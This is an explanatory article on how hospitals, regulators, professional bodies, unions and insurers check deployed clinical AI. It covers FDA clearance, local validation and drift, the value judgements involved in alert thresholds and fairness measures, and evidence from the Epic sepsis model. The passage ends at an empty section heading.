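# How professional bodies, unions and insurers help set the checks on deployed AI in health care

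## What does checking a deployed AI system involve, and who does it today?

Hospitals, clinics and health insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will get worse, read scans, write up consultations and process claims. Deployed AI means any such system in routine use on real patients, staff or claims, rather than still in development or trials. Verifying deployed AI means checking, with evidence, that a system does what people need it to do in the place where they use it. Engineers, doctors, nurses, hospital managers, regulators and insurers do different parts of this work, and there is no settled health policy on how they should share it.

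Of 2,203 US hospitals that answered a survey, 81% used AI in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). About 77% used generative AI, mostly to draft clinical notes from recorded conversations. About 70% used predictive AI, which estimates the chance of a future event, most often to forecast which inpatients were at risk.

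A deterioration alert is a typical predictive AI system. The software reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results from the electronic health record and turns them into a risk score. When the score passes a set level, called the alert threshold, the software pages a nurse or an emergency team.

### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a hospital runs the alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 go on to deteriorate. (The numbers are invented.)

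| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the alert catches (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of stable patients who set it off (95 of 950, or 10%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%). A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more deteriorating patients.

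If the same software is used in a hospital with healthier patients, where only 10 in 1,000 deteriorate, and its sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, it catches 8 patients and raises 99 false alarms. Its positive predictive value drops to about 7%. Nurses there answer twelve false alarms for every real one, compared with two or three in the first hospital, and they may reasonably start to ignore the pager. A correctly reported accuracy figure from one hospital can therefore mislead the next. In practice, sensitivity and the false-positive rate tend to shift as well.

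### From clearance to withdrawal

In the United States the first check, where it applies, is clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Some alerts don't need clearance, because in 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, provided that clinicians can review the basis of its advice. Clearance also fits awkwardly with models that a hospital builds for its own use. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

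Where clearance does apply, the evidence behind it is often thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had allowed onto the market by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. The search will have missed some studies, but it would have to have missed hundreds for the evidence not to be thin. Lunde partly blames clearance routes that rely on a new device's similarity to an older one.

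The next step is local acceptance testing, in which the hospital tries the system on its own patients and data, before general use or in its first stage. For the alert, staff might run the software on last year's records, then on live patients with the pager muted, and compare its scores with what happened. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and governance problems, also recommends simulating the workflow, reporting results separately for subgroups of patients, and planning in advance how to revert to the old way of working. It recommends testing the whole pathway too, including what clinicians do with the output. That seems right, because even an alert with excellent sensitivity has no effect if it goes to a phone nobody carries.

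An AI product that worked at one site may fail at another because the patients, the equipment or how often nurses record a pulse may differ. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends local validation in addition to regulatory clearance whenever such conditions differ materially from those in which the product was developed. Nigam Shah of Stanford University told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that companies have every incentive to train a model once and sell it many times, which puts models into settings where they may not work.

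Advocates of local testing less often mention that it can involve too few cases to give precise results. In the hospital with 10 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, catching 8 of the 10 is compatible with a true sensitivity between about 44% and 97%. Splitting those ten patients by sex or ethnicity would make the figures almost meaningless. A small hospital may need years of data, or partners, to check for bias at all.

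Once the alert is live, monitoring should detect drift, a change in performance over time caused by changes in patients, equipment, practice or the software. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of US regulatory gaps, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model that researchers followed for 19 weeks after deployment. Its area under the curve (the probability that it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it) averaged about 0.70 but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. Chance would give 0.5. An overall figure can also stay level while performance falls in one hospital or one group of patients.

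Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look wrong. If the team responds to an alarm by treating the patient, and the patient recovers, the records will show an alarm with no deterioration after it, and a simple count will wrongly record a false positive. There is plenty of advice on monitoring, but *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a scoping review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence about it from systems in routine care.

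Incident reporting catches individual events that don't show up in averages. US hospitals must already tell the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have contributed to a death. In August 2026 ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, expanded its problem-reporting network to capture and investigate AI errors. But reporting tends to miss cases where the software should have sounded an alarm and didn't, because staff can attribute the patient's decline to the illness and have no reason to suspect the software.

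Software also changes after purchase. The FDA lets a manufacturer file a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the modifications it expects to make and how it will validate them. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*. Some developers go further and test each new version in controlled experiments before release. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a note-writing system. But a manufacturer's plan doesn't cover changes the hospital makes, such as buying a new blood analyser or altering how nurses chart, which also change the alert's inputs.

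The last part of checking is withdrawing a system when necessary. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, urged hospitals in November 2026 to settle who has authority over a system before they introduce it, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Hospitals must name who can override a single output on the spot, who can suspend the system across a unit, and who decides that it is safe to restart. Otherwise, a nurse who distrusts the alert can only ignore it, patient by patient. Switching the alert off is also risky if staff have stopped doing the manual checks it replaced.

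### The regulator's position after clearance

After clearance, the manufacturer must handle complaints and report serious harm, but no general FDA rule requires anyone to measure how a device performs in each hospital that uses it. In January 2025 the agency published guidance, which is still a draft, on managing AI devices over their whole life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The guidance will not be legally binding even when it is final.

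For generative AI the FDA is at an earlier point. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on risk assessment, evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The business lobby supported that approach, with refinements, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Patients, health care providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

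The most concrete step is an FDA contract with ECRI, which ECRI announced in December 2026, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes an advisory group of hospitals, public dashboards and more than 12 months of data, with recruitment of hospitals running to March 2027. So the FDA is paying to learn how such monitoring could work, but does not yet require it.

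### Who holds which power

*From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, notes that in many health systems the key decisions about validation and oversight fall to individual organisations. Inside a hospital, these decisions usually belong to a governance group, the committee that approves, monitors and withdraws AI systems. Several outside bodies can put pressure on that committee, some much more strongly than others.

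| Actor | What it can do about a deployed alert |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Refuse clearance, order a recall, penalise the manufacturer |
| Software maker | Change, repair or withdraw the product everywhere |
| Hospital | Choose, test, adjust, suspend or drop it |
| Professional body | Publish standards for its use and lobby for them |
| Licensing board | Discipline a clinician who misuses it; it has no hold on the software |
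| Union | Bargain over it with the employer and enforce the agreement |
| Accreditor | Inspect the hospital and withhold a certificate |
| Liability insurer | Set the price and conditions of cover, or refuse cover |
| Health insurer | Decide whether to pay for care that involves it |

The British Medical Association, for doctors, and the Royal College of Nursing are both professional bodies and unions, so they can publish guidance on AI and also bargain with employers about it. The American Medical Association (AMA) is only a professional body. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the AMA published a brief in November 2026 assigning separate responsibilities for clinical AI to physicians, developers and health care organisations. The AMA's position may be right even though physicians have an interest in sharing the liability.

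The force of a rule depends on where it is written down. Suppose a rule requires the hospital to measure the alert's sensitivity every three months, and the hospital stops doing so.

Failing to follow voluntary guidance from a professional body, such as the US radiologists' standard for imaging AI, has no immediate consequence. Years later, a patient's lawyer may offer the guidance in court as evidence of what careful practice looks like. If the rule is a condition of certification, the accreditor can demand a correction and eventually withdraw the certificate. The effect of losing a certificate depends on who else relies on it. General hospital accreditation in the US matters a great deal because Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, accepts it as proof that a hospital meets federal conditions for payment.

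If an employer breaks a clause in a union contract, the union can file a grievance, and in the US an arbitrator can usually order the employer to comply. British law presumes that collective agreements are not binding in court, so unions there rely more on individual employment contracts and the threat of industrial action. A vendor that breaks its purchase contract with a hospital may owe damages. If the hospital breaches a term of its insurance, it may have to pay for a claim itself or face a higher premium the next year. Only a statute lets the state intervene, with fines or court orders, and some statutes also let the injured person sue.

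### How many hospitals test their own systems

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, by Paige Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025), draws on the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, 61% checked them for accuracy and 44% checked them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. The last two figures are shares of the hospitals that used models, and they count only checks on local data, according to MedTech Dive. As shares of all hospitals, they are roughly 40% and 29%.

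The numbers were somewhat better a year later, in the 2024 round of the survey, which Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyzed in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Among hospitals with predictive models, 66% had evaluated most or all of them locally for accuracy, 53% had done so for bias, and 53% monitored most or all of them after deployment. About 47% did all three, while a third did none for most of their models.

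When hospitals that had checked even a few of their models are counted, rather than only those that had checked "most or all", the 2024 shares rise to 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. The stricter threshold does less to explain the gap between kinds of hospital. In the same survey, 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%.

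These figures are self-reported by the roughly half of hospitals that replied. One person at each hospital ticked a box for the share of models evaluated and was not asked how good the evaluation was or whether anyone acted on it, so I think the percentages are more likely to be too high than too low.

The hospitals that tested most thoroughly were not the quickest to adopt generative AI, either. In 2024, 40% of hospitals that ran all three checks already used it, compared with 61% of those that ran only one and 28% of those that ran none. Use of generative AI has more than doubled since then. Richwine and colleagues' 2025 figures cover adoption but not testing, so the latest national data on local checks predate most of that growth.

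## Which choices in a safety or fairness check are not technical?

A hospital that tests its own AI gets figures such as 80% sensitivity or a 10% false-positive rate. Someone then has to decide whether those figures are good enough. The case for giving doctors, nurses and patients a part in that decision usually runs like this:

1. Any pass mark accepts more errors of one kind in order to have fewer of another.
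2. Data can show how often each error happens and what it leads to, but not how much it matters.
3. So somebody has to choose how much each error matters.
4. Engineers have no special authority to make that choice.

Philosophers of science call the general form of this the argument from inductive risk. Its first premise is a little too strong, because parts of a check are purely technical, such as whether the software reads laboratory results in the right units, or whether about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of deteriorating do deteriorate. And if a new version of an alert catches more cases with fewer false alarms, nobody needs to weigh one against the other. But setting the alert threshold does require weighing missed cases against false alarms.

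### Setting the alert threshold

Suppose a hospital must choose between two thresholds for an alert that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have it. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 30 | 20 | 38 |
| Loose threshold | 40 | 10 | 190 |

The loose threshold catches 10 more cases and adds 152 false alarms, so it is better only if a caught case is worth more than about 15 false alarms. More testing could show how many deaths early antibiotics prevent, or how long each false alarm keeps a nurse from other patients, but people would still have to judge how many of those interruptions to accept to save a life.

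Choosing an alert threshold with a standard statistic still involves a judgement about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, although the statistic can hide it. Accuracy, the share of patients whom the software classifies correctly, is 94% at the strict threshold and 80% at the loose one, but switching the alert off scores highest, at 95%. The Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, is higher at the loose threshold (0.60) than at the strict one (0.56). The rankings differ because accuracy gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, while the Youden index gives a missed case 19 times as much weight in a hospital with 19 patients without sepsis for every one with it. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the Youden index for choosing thresholds and want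 the choice to rest on medical arguments instead.

The best threshold follows from the weights. Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis, B the benefit of an alert if the patient has it, and H the harm of an alert if the patient doesn't. An alert is worth raising when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The best alert threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a caught case. If a caught case is worth 9 false alarms, the software should alert when the risk reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is worth 19, the threshold drops to 5%. The break-even figure of 15.2 false alarms gives a threshold of 6.2%, which is also the share of the loose threshold's extra alerts that are correct (10 of 162). Across all the loose threshold's alerts, 17% are correct, so anyone who judges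 it by that figure might overrate it.

The formula assumes that the software's probabilities are right and that every false alarm does the same harm, although later ones do more harm if nurses start to ignore the pager.

Evidence only partly determines B and H. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, doctors should prescribe the drug at a heart-attack risk of 10% or more. If the drug worked twice as well, the threshold would be 5%. A trial can establish how well the drug works, but not whether the side effect is as bad as a heart attack.

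Decision-curve analysis, the method that Vickers and colleagues explain, uses the same rule to compare systems. For a threshold probability t and n patients, it calculates

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last term, t / (1 − t), equals H / B. It works like an exchange rate, converting false alarms into the number of caught cases they cancel out. In the sepsis example:

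| Value of a caught case | Threshold probability | Net benefit per 1,000, strict | Net benefit per 1,000, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 25.8 | 18.9 |
| 19 false alarms | 5% | 28.0 | 30.0 |

Analysts plot net benefit over a range of thresholds because people who disagree about the weights can still agree on the system. In the guide's prostate-cancer example, using a prediction model to choose whom to biopsy beats the alternatives for everyone except people who would want a biopsy at a risk below 2% or 3%. This limits the argument from value judgements, because disagreement about the weights sometimes doesn't change which option is best. In the sepsis example it does, because reasonable people could consider a caught case worth more or less than 15 false alarms.

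Clinicians can disagree widely about where to set a threshold. ADNEX is a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. But Van Calster and colleagues report that thresholds suggested in discussions with clinicians from several countries ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, the limit is 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one, and at 40% it is 1.5.

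Breast screening involves a similar choice at a larger scale. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* simulated an AI system that rules out low-risk mammograms so that radiologists don't have to read them. With a cut-off score of 0.20, radiologists would read 85,220 fewer scans, of which 223 would show cancer. With a cut-off of 0.05, they would read 41,127 fewer, of which 49 would show cancer. If radiologists find more cancers among the scans they still read, the numbers of missed cancers fall to 121 and zero. Without that improvement, the higher cut-off saves about 250 readings for each additional scan with cancer that goes unread. The paper takes the 0.20 cut-off from the Youden index, but it doesn't recommend either cut-off.

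### Fairness measures that conflict

Bias checks compare a system's errors between groups of patients, and the usual measures can conflict. In a hypothetical example, a disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, with 1,000 people in each group. A hospital requires its software to have 80% sensitivity and a 50% positive predictive value in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
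| People with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 160 | 80 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |

A healthy person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B. Better programming can't remove this gap while the two required figures stay as they are. Group A has more disease, so it has more correct alerts. A positive predictive value of 50% means one false alarm for each correct alert, so group A also has more false alarms.

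The general rule is an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out. If p is the share of a group with the disease and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same PPV but different disease rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the software raises no false alarms.

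*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about risk scores before anyone applies a threshold. It considers three fairness conditions: a score of, say, 20% means a 20% risk in each group; people with the disease have the same average score in both groups; and so do people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal disease rates or the software predicts perfectly. They can nearly hold only if one of those two situations is nearly true. The theorem also covers human judgement, so replacing the alert with a doctor would not avoid the trade-off.

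Both papers arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a program used in American courts to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

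Not every gap between groups follows from the mathematics. If the hospital in the example found a false-positive rate of 30% in group A, with sensitivity still at 80%, only 40% of that group's alerts would be correct, and the difference in disease rates could not explain that. The recorded disease rates may also be wrong, for instance because doctors have missed more cases in group B.

A gap between the groups' false-positive rates does not prove unfairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, show that a group's rate depends on how risk is spread within it. If the hospital extended the software to another 800 healthy people in group A and none of them triggered an alarm, that group's rate would halve to 10%, although the same 160 people would still get false alarms.

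A hospital can equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold, but this can make alerts less reliable for one group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with two groups, whose base rates are 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 50% risk, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the software misses 28.2% of cases in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% brings both of its error rates within two percentage points of the first group's, but only about 54% of its alerts are then correct, compared with 73% in the first group. Under the threshold formula, the lower threshold also means that a false alarm counts for less, relative to a caught case, in the second group. Someone has to justify that difference, and there may be good reasons for it, such as making up for past neglect.

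Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which measure to relax. A sensible choice depends on what happens to people after an alert. If it leads to an invasive test, the main concern is false alarms for healthy people. If it brings extra visits from a nurse, the main concern is sick people whom the software misses. Clinicians and patients generally know more about these consequences than the engineers who calculate the error rates.

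### Choosing what to predict

Developers can build in unfairness when they choose the outcome that the software will predict, before anyone sets a threshold or compares groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that picked out patients with complex needs for extra help. US health systems used algorithms of this kind for millions of patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need.

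The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore underestimated their needs. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

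*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that this algorithm would have passed a conventional validity test. That is right if the test compares predicted costs with actual costs. The algorithm would have failed a test that compared its predictions with how ill patients were, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem. Whoever writes a verification standard therefore also has to choose which outcome to test against, and using the developer's choice would repeat the fault.

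The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. The paper also reports that Obermeyer's team later built a corrected version of the algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate.

Some checks now look directly for a poorly chosen prediction target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question on whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The answer depends on the use. Future cost is a natural target for actuarial work but a poor one for choosing which patients in a care-management programme get a nurse. An insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* described algorithms in almost every part of its business, including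 both of these.

Medical societies have been taking race out of clinical formulas. In 2023, an American Thoracic Society panel decided that doctors should stop considering race when they interpret lung tests, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. Removing race would not have fixed the cost algorithm, because its bias came from the target it predicted, not from race as an input.

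The designers of the standard equation for estimating kidney function included race because it made the estimates more accurate (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024, *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*). From 2020, major hospitals objected, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force eventually recommended a new equation without race to balance performance and equity. Measuring accuracy could not have settled the dispute, because people disagreed about how much accuracy should count.

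### Whose weights?

If the argument from value judgements works, engineers shouldn't decide alone how much weight to give missed cases and false alarms. The argument doesn't show that doctors or nurses should decide. Clinicians know what a missed case looks like and what a false alarm leads to, but patients live with most of the results.

Patients and clinicians can also differ a great deal in how they weigh missed cancers against false alarms. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 health professionals in Britain about a scan for bowel cancer. Participants chose between a standard scan and one that found more cancers but raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median patient would accept 4,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, while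 the median professional would accept 1,250.

The patients' figure of 4,250 needless colonoscopies for each extra cancer found is hard to defend if taken literally. The researchers told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 person in 500, so that many colonoscopies would mean eight or nine perforations. The figure was also the highest on offer, and 27 of the patients would not refuse the more sensitive scan at any number. Of 47 participants who at first accepted every false alarm, 16 stopped doing so after seeing slides about the harms. But women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* also wanted the software set to high sensitivity, after hearing that this would cause more false alarms.

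Cancer screening may not be a good guide to other systems, though. A patient may never notice a false sepsis alarm, but the nurse who answers it has less time for other patients on the ward. Decisions about how to weigh false alarms against missed cases should therefore include nurses' views, although nurses also have an interest in getting fewer alarms.

Clinicians also disagree among themselves. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) asked 200 English general practitioners (GPs) how many patients without cancer they would refer urgently in order to find one with it. The median answer was 33, which implies a risk threshold of 2.9%, close to the 3% that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends. But 17% of the GPs would accept 90 or more. In *Do Language Models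 Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians each decide 50 hypothetical cases. In 24 of the cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The researchers chose the cases to be dilemmas, so the result doesn't show how often doctors split over ordinary ones. It does show that a single doctor on a governance group can't represent the profession's values, let alone those of patients.

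Software can avoid this problem by reporting the risk and letting each doctor and patient choose the threshold. That suits a decision about a biopsy, where there is time to talk. But a sepsis alert must either page someone or not, so the hospital has to set the threshold in advance.

An engineer could accept all this and still see no need for clinicians or patients on the committee, because researchers can survey hundreds of people and put their average weights into the formula. Yu and colleagues describe several established methods, including the standard gamble, in which people choose between living in poor health for certain and taking a chance on either full health or death. Researchers infer how bad people think poor health is from the odds at which they can't decide. The objection is serious because a survey of 200 patients is likely to represent patients better than two volunteers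 at a monthly meeting.

Survey answers are an unreliable basis for these choices, however. The GPs whom Kostopoulou and colleagues studied also rated how bad it was to miss a cancer and how bad it was to refer someone needlessly. The difference between those ratings predicted their decisions about hypothetical patients, but the number of false alarms they said they would accept, which is the number the formula needs, did not. Averaging the answers also overrides people who disagree with the average. And surveys cover only the questions someone thought to include. Asking patients how many false alarms they would tolerate would not have revealed that an algorithm was predicting cost.

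The other reply is that people who fill in a questionnaire lack power. They can't tell whether the hospital used their answers, and can't object if it later moves the threshold to save money. Sherry Arnstein made this complaint about American city planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranked eight forms of participation by how much control they gave residents. She classed consultation as tokenism when it came with no assurance that officials would act on what they heard. The same doubt applies to giving people a seat without a vote. It also applies to calls for engagement in health AI, such as *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, unless they specify what the community can decide.

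A more modest proposal is to publish a system's values. A group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School has suggested labels for clinical AI that would show whether a tool favours, for example, saving money or aggressive treatment, according to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains that a label might show that a model's choices match those of most insurers where most patients would choose differently. In March 2026, Basu noted in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that nobody yet had the data to fill in such labels. Chandak and colleagues have since measured the priorities of 12 language models. Most of the models gave nearly the same answer every time, even on cases that split the physicians, so a hospital that relied on one model would apply that model's priorities to every patient. Labels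 would help a hospital choose between products, but they wouldn't give patients or staff any say over how the hospital sets up the product.

A hospital could survey patients and staff on how they weigh false alarms against missed cases, plot a decision curve across the range of answers, and have its governance group debate only the choices that change within that range. Patients would need their own voting members, because professionals voting on their behalf could underestimate how many false alarms patients would accept. In Boone and colleagues' study, the median patient would accept more than three times as many as the professionals would.

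## What do clinicians and nurses notice that performance figures miss?

Nurses and doctors who use a system every day learn how often it interrupts them, which patients it works poorly for and how much work it takes to correct. Much of this is missing from test results because the tests measure other things or rely on incomplete records. Sepsis alerts are the best-studied example.

### One sepsis alert, counted in different ways

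Epic Systems, a large US maker of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis but raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated in time by doctors.

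That last figure comes closest to measuring what nurses want to know about an alert, whether it adds anything to what staff have already worked out. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. An accuracy test may count the resulting alert as a success, even though it is useless to ward staff who already suspect the infection.

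Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and said the two sides had defined sepsis differently; Epic had used billing codes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the first model elsewhere produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

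Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It beat the first version at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

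| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row is per patient and the third is per alert. The software recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times, often long before developing sepsis or without ever developing it. A manager at Emory could correctly report that a quarter of flagged patients had sepsis, while a nurse there who had to answer every alert would see sepsis within 12 hours of about one alert in 22. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but did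 not make each one more accurate.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, said there were so many false alerts that she could hardly tell which ones were accurate, according to IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* gives her complaint some statistical support. It reported that the first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients. The research covered other hospitals, so it can't confirm what happened on her ward, but it is a good reason to calculate the figures for cancer wards separately.

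### Inputs that arrive late or not at all

The second Epic model can't give a reliable score during a patient's first hour in hospital without a blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The alert caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total.

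A warning could hardly have come much earlier for people who were already so ill on arrival. But a nurse who has heard that the alert catches 60% of cases may be wrongly reassured when no alert appears. Emergency staff are also likely to know why the blood count is late, for instance because nobody was free to draw the blood.

The second Epic model also uses nurses' recorded assessments, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A nurse with several very sick patients will treat them before recording any assessments.

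Late notes matter even more for software that predicts staffing. The magazine of National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, describes a system that, every four to five hours, uses whatever nurses have charted to predict how many nurses the next shift needs. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group based in California, told the magazine that Epic's software undercounts treatments such as continuous bladder irrigation, which requires a nurse to keep returning to the room. Another Kaiser nurse told National Nurses United that the software counts patient teaching only when the patient is about to go home.

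If nurses chart least when they are busiest, software that forecasts workload from their notes will underestimate the work on those shifts. Checking its forecasts against the charted workload wouldn't expose the error, because both come from the same incomplete notes. To find it, somebody would have to watch a few shifts and time the work.

### Outcomes that depend on what staff did

To measure how well a sepsis alert performs, analysts have to decide which patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition that counts an infection only if staff sent a sample for culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having had it, and the absence of an alert counts as correct.

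Under this definition, a false alarm can also count as a success. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help to meet the definition, which inflates the alert's measured accuracy. Successful early treatment can have the opposite effect by making a correct alert look false. Wong and colleagues thought the inflation was probably limited in their study, because recorded sepsis rates had not changed and all four health systems had used the older alert before. A hospital installing its first alert can't assume that the inflation will be limited.

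Outcome data are also slow to arrive. Staff assign billing codes after the patient has gone home, and 30-day mortality takes a month to measure. If a software update doubles the number of alarms, nurses will notice within a day.

Override rates are available immediately but are hard to interpret. A nurse may dismiss an alert because it is wrong, because the doctor is already treating the patient, or because other patients need her. A low override rate doesn't show that a system is good either, since nurses may be unable to override it or may fear being penalised if they do. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, 40% of nurses in facilities with automated predictions of patients' outcomes or discharge needs said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement, according to Advisory Board (2024). In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs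 — and patient care* (2026), Pa Vue, a Kaiser advice-line nurse and union representative, said she had seen nurses marked down for going against software recommendations.

### Work that the accuracy figure leaves out

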